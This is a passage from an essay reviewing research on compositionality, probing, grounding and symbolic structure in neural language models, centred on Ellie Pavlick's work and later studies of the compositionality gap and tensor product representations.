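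Some details of the experiments support the objection. The training data for Kim and Linzen's networks never included a phrase like "the cake on the plate" as a subject, whereas children occasionally hear such subjects. In one collection of speech to children, Kim and Linzen found 13 sentences with this kind of phrase as a subject and more than 100 with it as an object. They say nobody has yet tested whether people could generalize from objects to subjects without any examples of such subjects. Later work also suggests that pretraining matters. A 2020 study by Furrer and colleagues found that a pretrained model could match or beat networks designed specifically for SCAN.

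But the objection does not account for all the failures. BERT was pretrained on ordinary English, and it still ignored "not" in simple sentences and matched human judgments of phrases poorly. Pavlick also cites Yanaka and colleagues (2019), who found that BERT did not systematically apply rules about which words can replace others in a valid inference. Other researchers found that replacing "movie" with "film" could change the predictions of leading models. People may be inconsistent in many ways, but that does not make these errors acceptable. The objection is strongest against treating a score near zero on SCAN or COGS as a measure of what pretrained models can do.

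BERT's 0% on negated sentences is also no guide to how a system of 2026 handles "not" in a conversation.

### Two known steps and an unknown whole

One old failure, the compositionality gap, persisted in the models of 2024 and early 2025. Press and colleagues named it in 2022, when they showed that GPT-3 models could often answer two questions separately but not the question that combined them. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) found the gap in newer models and then examined how the models reached their correct answers.

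One of their 18 tasks goes from a book to its author's year of birth. For *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, the first step gives John Boyne and the second gives 1971. If the book is x, the author is f(x) and the year is g(f(x)). The prompt contained ten solved examples followed by a new title, with no explanation of the task. The researchers used separate prompts to check whether the model could name the author given the book, and the year given the author. The gap is the share of cases in which a model gets the combination wrong, out of those in which it gets both steps right.

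Khandelwal and Pavlick compared models on four tasks, with 100 examples of each. One was the book task. The other three were finding a word's opposite and translating that opposite into Spanish, adding 100 to a number and doubling the result, and naming the capital of the country where a park is located.

| Models compared | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters | 72% → 39% |
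| OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters | 74% → 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1 | 41% → 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% → 18% |

Increasing model size helped less and less, and the gap did not shrink at all between Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and the instruction-tuned version with 405 billion. Reasoning models produce intermediate text before they answer, so they can name the author before finding the year. That may explain o4-mini's advantage, but OpenAI has not published enough about the model to confirm it.

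Part of the gap may arise because models have to guess the task from examples. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster as model size increased, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama came much closer to closing it, though a clear gap remained overall.

To see how a model arrives at a correct answer, they used the logit lens to read word probabilities off its intermediate layers. They worked mainly with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 and looked for the intermediate answer. They scored each word as 1 divided by its rank, so the most probable word in the vocabulary scores 1 and the tenth most probable scores 0.1.

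Khandelwal and Pavlick found two patterns, which they call compositional and direct processing. When the model had to turn "bogus" into "auténtico", processing was compositional: the English opposite, "authentic", typically became prominent in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. When the model went from a movie to its director's year of birth, processing was direct, and the year appeared without any detectable trace of the director. Most cases clearly fitted one pattern or the other. In 82% of cases, the highest score of the intermediate answer, such as "authentic" or the director, was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5.

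The choice between the two seems to depend on how the model's vectors are arranged. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether a single shift, like the one from "king" to "queen" in the analogy test, could turn each movie's vector into the vector for the right year. They estimated the best shift for each task from 100 examples and measured how well it worked on the rest. The better it worked, the weaker the trace of the intermediate answer, with a straight-line relationship accounting for 65% of the variation between tasks (r² = 0.65). In four other models, r² was between 0.61 and 0.75. Khandelwal and Pavlick hypothesize that a model answers directly when training has already given it a good representation of the whole relation, and otherwise works through the steps.

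Processing a task in steps did not make the model much more accurate. The strength of the intermediate trace accounted for only 22% of the variation in accuracy between tasks (r² = 0.22), and the trace was often present when the final answer was wrong. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of whether the model reached it compositionally.

These findings depend on the logit lens, which detects only information stored in a form that the model's output vocabulary can express. The researchers could also look only for the first token of each name, so the model might represent the director in a way they missed. A second decoding method showed broadly the same two patterns, but its link to the arrangement of the vectors was weaker (r² = 0.30). The correlation is also based on only 12 tasks, because the model solved too few examples of the other six.

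The lens also can't show that the model uses the intermediate answer, so Khandelwal and Pavlick ran a causal intervention. While the model was finding the Spanish opposite of one word, they inserted an internal state from a run in which it was finding the German opposite of another word. The original answer became much less likely, and the Spanish opposite of the second word became more likely. The inserted state must have carried the second word's opposite, which the model then translated into Spanish. The effect was smaller in tasks about companies, so the evidence that models use the intermediate answer is strongest for opposites and translation.

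Lake and Baroni's "jump" test measured whether a network could use a known word in new combinations. Although they did not test it, Khandelwal and Pavlick would expect compositional processing to help with this more than direct processing, because a model that has stored only a mapping from movies to years has nothing to reuse when the question changes.

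## Representation, behavior and the lab's later work

Pavlick's central argument in the review is that linguists should judge what a model represents separately from what it does, because the two kinds of evidence conflict. Probes find information about agents and patients in BERT's vectors, yet models often draw inferences as if that information were missing.

She cites two studies of such failures. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested versions of BERT trained for natural language inference and found that they relied on shortcuts such as word overlap. Such a model tends to accept that "The lawyer thanked the doctor" follows from "The doctor thanked the lawyer", because the sentences share every word. Sinha and colleagues (2021) scrambled the words of test sentences and found that models of this type still performed well.

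### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence (what a speaker knows) from performance (what the speaker does on a given occasion). English speakers get lost in "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped" even though they know every rule it follows, and the usual explanation is that their memory is limited.

Pavlick makes a similar distinction for models. Training produces, together, a process that turns text into representations and a process that turns representations into behavior, such as an inference. When probes succeed but inferences fail, the fault may lie only in the second process. In that case, linguists could still learn about word meaning from the first.

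Such a gap is plausible because language models learn to predict likely text, whether or not it is true, so they may produce nonsense that resembles their training text. Pavlick says that focusing on output risks "conflating performance with competence".

The results on scrambled sentences are weak evidence against competence. If the words alone are enough to get most of the answers on a benchmark, a model can do well without using their order. The probing results and the failures also come from somewhat different networks. Most of the favorable probes examined BERT with only its initial training, while the failures occurred after further training on inference.

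But Pavlick's reply has a weakness too, because a successful probe does not show that the model uses what the probe finds. A linguist can reveal people's hidden competence by giving them more time or a pencil. Making the same argument about models requires comparable evidence that the encoded information can affect what they do.

*Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), who trained a transformer on a task with hidden variables that could recombine in new ways. A probe could decode the variables from the network's internal activity, but the network failed on unfamiliar combinations. It succeeded only when the researchers added a second network that received the decoded variables as input. The original network had the information but failed to use it, as Pavlick's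 argument would suggest. Still, anyone relying on the probe alone would have badly overestimated what that network could do.

Good performance can also mislead. Vegner and colleagues cite a transformer trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan that predicted the next turn extremely well. But its internal map contained roads that don't exist, and far fewer of its routes were valid when researchers forced it to take detours.

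### Two questions for linguists

Pavlick asks researchers to decide which of two questions a study is meant to answer. One is whether a model implements an existing theory of meaning. To answer it, they must state the theory precisely enough to say what would count as an implementation. If the theory holds that "dog" contributes the same meaning whether it is the agent or the patient, they should look for a single representation of "dog" that the model uses in both roles.

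Pavlick points out that many tests of systematicity measure only behavior, even though they cite Fodor and Pylyshyn, whose claim was about the structure of mental representations. Vegner and colleagues make the same criticism of more recent benchmarks.

The other question is whether linguists can turn a model's behavior into a new theory. They would need to state the theory explicitly enough that its predictions could fail, then test those predictions in experiments on people. The priming experiment with loving and handcuffed arms would be one such test.

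Both are reasonable aims, but researchers who don't choose between them can end up treating every result as favorable. They can call the model an implementation of the established theory when it agrees with that theory and an interesting alternative when it doesn't. Pavlick comes close to this when she suggests that BERT's odd word senses may be a feature rather than a flaw. That suggestion becomes a scientific claim only once someone specifies which human data would refute it.

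### From probes to causal tests

Pavlick's early research relied on probing, a kind of evidence she later argued for going beyond. After the first probing study of ELMo and BERT, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) probed BERT layer by layer for the steps that older language-processing systems carried out in sequence, including parts of speech, syntax, semantic roles and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The steps seemed to appear across BERT's layers in roughly the same order.

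In *Podcast episode*, Potts and Alic (2022) asked Pavlick how this work began. She called it exploratory and said the team had not set out to test a hypothesis. Scores for all the steps tended to peak in the middle layers, and the researchers had tried several ways of defining the layer at which a step happens. Pavlick would have liked to claim that BERT's handling of semantic roles causally depends on its handling of parts of speech, but the order of the layers can't establish that.

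Her lab later ran into the same difficulty with Hex, a board game like Go but simpler. As a model got better at the game, probes for the relevant concepts got better too, but the researchers could not find evidence that learning a concept caused the improvement in play.

Pavlick therefore proposed a stricter test for having a concept. Besides behaving correctly, a model that has the concept "noun" should meet three conditions:

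1. A probe can tell from the model's internal state that "cat" is a noun.
2. The same probe, reading the same part of the network, works for "dog" and every other noun.
3. Removing that part changes the model's output, because it no longer treats the word as a noun.

The second condition rules out a model that has merely stored a separate fact about each word. The third rules out unused information.

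In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, Pavlick (2023) describes an experiment along these lines that she ran with Charles Lovering. They trained several image classifiers to name arrangements of shapes with invented words such as "dax" and "wug". The right name depended on the shape (oval, rectangle or polygon), the layout (horizontal, vertical or ring) and the stroke (smooth or fuzzy). These features have only 18 combinations, so a network could learn each combination as a whole. Nothing in the training explicitly encouraged the networks to encode the three features separately.

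The networks did so anyway. The researchers could identify each feature from a weighted sum of the activity in one layer. The same sum identified a given shape whether the picture was a "dax" or a "wix", so the networks reused the representation across names. The researchers could also remove information about shape from a layer without damaging what the network encoded about layout or stroke. A program with a separate variable for each feature would have the same two properties.

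This is good evidence that a network can learn separate, reusable concepts without being designed to. But the task was about pictures, and three distinct features determined every answer, while word meanings rarely divide so neatly. The two findings Pavlick emphasizes also bear more on reuse and separability than on the third condition, the effect on output.

She turns to other experiments for that. Meng and colleagues (2022) edited a language model's internal record of Pierre Curie's field, changing it to medicine. The model's predictions about his professional achievements then changed to match. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) found parts of language models that encode whether a noun is singular, and switching these parts off and on often had the intended effects. The lab's later interventions on translation and two-step questions continue this approach.

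Pavlick accepts that looking inside a model sets a higher standard than psychologists can apply to people. She argues that a system nobody understands can't explain the human mind, however well it performs, and that its failures don't rule it out. In 2023 she acknowledged that the methods were new and that evidence was still lacking for logical inference and variable binding (keeping track of what a symbol stands for at a given moment).

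### Meaning without grounding

The review left out grounding because researchers had not yet analyzed models that combine text with images or video in as much depth as text-only models. The best-known objection on this subject predates the review and comes from Bender and Koller (2020), who define meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and what a speaker intends to communicate. A language model receives only the forms, so they conclude that its training "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning".

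Pavlick replies that their definition is disputed. According to conceptual role semantics, a word gets its meaning from the role it plays in thought and inference, and communication is only one of its uses. For example, someone can invent a notation to solve a problem and mean something by each symbol without planning to show it to anyone. On this view, whether a model has meanings depends on how its internal concepts relate to one another.

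A second version of the objection is that reference requires contact with the world, regardless of the speaker's intentions. Pavlick answers with the example of her grandmother, Jean Pavlick. Readers who have never met her can still refer to her, because they learned the name from someone who has. A model that learns "red" from human writing could inherit the word's reference in the same way. The comparison is imperfect because readers already have some experience of grandmothers to attach the name to, while a text-only model has no experience to attach any word to. The dispute is over whether a model can borrow reference for its whole vocabulary at once.

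Pavlick proposes to make the question empirical by comparing how a model's concepts are arranged with how things are arranged in perception. If a mapping between the two preserves the relations among concepts, then any computation on the perceptual side could in principle be done on the text side.

In one experiment, Pavlick's lab gave language models a few examples that paired words for colors or directions with representations of those colors or directions. A person who learns which way is north and which way is east can work out south and west, and a model with the right relations among its words should be able to do something similar. The largest models did significantly better than chance, but far from perfectly. After examples of the primary and secondary colors and 54 shades of pink and red, a model could find the word for a distant color such as navy.

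Abdou and colleagues had found that the relations among color words in language models resemble the perceived similarities among the colors, except for words with several senses, such as "orange" and "violet". Pavlick counts these exceptions in the models' favor, since the meaning of "orange" should reflect more than a color. That is reasonable for "orange", but the theory would be stronger if it predicted in advance which words should deviate.

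A further experiment used a linear projection to connect an image-processing network to a language model trained only on text. A linear projection can do little more than rotate and stretch one set of vectors to fit another. The language model's captions were surprisingly detailed when the image network had also learned from language. When the network had learned from images alone, the captions were right only in general outline, with a tennis racket described as a baseball bat. This suggests that text and images lead to broadly similar arrangements of concepts, and that some of the finer agreement comes from the image network's training on language. Pavlick says further work would be needed to show that the two systems compute with their concepts in the same way.

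Tests that use only text are harder to interpret. Language models did much worse than people on problems such as getting a sofa onto a roof without a pulley, ladder or crane. But the researchers had no grounded model for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether a lack of grounding caused the poor results. Pavlick's lab tried to make that comparison by training models on cooking videos, with and without grounding, and found no measurable difference. She doesn't use this as evidence for her view, because the language was so restricted and the team may have combined the video and text badly.

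The lab has also studied a model trained without language. Pavlick told Potts and Alic that the model learned to predict where objects in a simulated 3D world would move next. Probes could then use its internal states to distinguish many of about 20 verbs, such as "roll" and "slide". "Drop" and "fall" were harder to tell apart because the movement is almost the same and the model had no information about whether anything had been holding the object. Different kinds of grounding may therefore help with different verbs.

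### The dispute over symbols

The remaining dispute is whether neural networks contain symbols, which are discrete units that keep their identity as rules combine them. In 2023 Pavlick assumed that explaining human thought requires some form of symbolic structure, and asked whether networks could learn it.

Two years later she co-wrote *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025), which challenges the traditional view more broadly. It uses the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the computational level, which describes the problem a system solves, and the algorithmic level, which describes the representations and steps it uses. She and her coauthors argue that symbols remain useful at the computational level. The old case for symbols at the algorithmic level rested on human abilities such as combining ideas in new ways, but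 neural networks now do similar things. For instance, about 67% of sentences generated by GPT-2 had a syntactic structure that matched no sentence in its training data.

This applies Pavlick's caution about behavior to people. If different mechanisms can produce the same behavior, we can't tell from the behavior alone which one the mind uses. The argument does not prove that networks lack symbols, and Griffiths and colleagues leave open the possibility that networks implement them. They also acknowledge large differences between networks and people. Language models learn from trillions of words, whereas a child needs perhaps 10 million to 100 million.

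One of those co-authors has since presented evidence that networks do have internal symbolic structure. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network's vectors follow a scheme called a tensor product representation. In this scheme, each word is a "filler" that occupies a "role", such as agent. The scheme multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, then adds the results across all filler-role pairs.

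Suppose dog is (2, 1), man is (1, 3), agent is (1, 0) and patient is (0, 1). If we leave out the verb, "dog bites man" becomes (2, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 3) = (2, 1, 1, 3), and "man bites dog" becomes (1, 3, 2, 1). Adding only the word vectors would give (3, 4) for both. McCoy and colleagues fitted the version W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b to networks, where f and r are the filler and role vectors, ⊗ is the multiplication just described, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result.

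They applied this to GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model with public weights, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and English grammar. They replaced the model's vectors for the input in every layer with vectors calculated from the formula. With the best choice of roles, average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original on every task.

They also edited individual parts. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" as a modifier of the object and added the one for "polite" as a modifier of the subject. GPT-OSS then responded as though the sentence were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%. This comes close to meeting Pavlick's test, since the structure is identifiable, recurs across sentences and affects the output. But the researchers had to specify the roles in advance,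 and the inputs followed fixed patterns.

In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) argue that the same structure explains why several older methods work. If a vector is a sum of filler–role pairs, a linear probe can recover the agent by undoing the multiplication for that role. Analogies work because changing the filler in one role shifts the vector by the same amount whatever else the sentence contains. For simple sentences about people in 77 occupations, this formula accounted for over 90% of the variation in the vectors of models built to represent sentences, and over 60% in general language models. These sentences all had the same form, so the result may not extend to ordinary text.

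McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks approximate symbol systems without fully implementing them. This conclusion gives symbols a larger role at the algorithmic level than the 2025 article did. Vegner and colleagues, who reviewed earlier evidence, were more doubtful. They found that models sometimes have systematic representations but often use shortcuts, and that it is hard to tell how much models use those representations in unfamiliar situations.

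The 2026 results do not settle that last question. McCoy and colleagues withheld some filler–role pairs while fitting their formula, and it still predicted the vectors for those pairs better than chance on every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic. But they did not withhold the pairs from the networks' own training. They suggest that a network may develop well-structured representations only for combinations it has encountered, which would explain why networks with compositional representations can still fail on new combinations. If so, some of the failures that Pavlick attributed to how networks use their representations would occur earlier, when the network turns an unfamiliar sentence into a representation.
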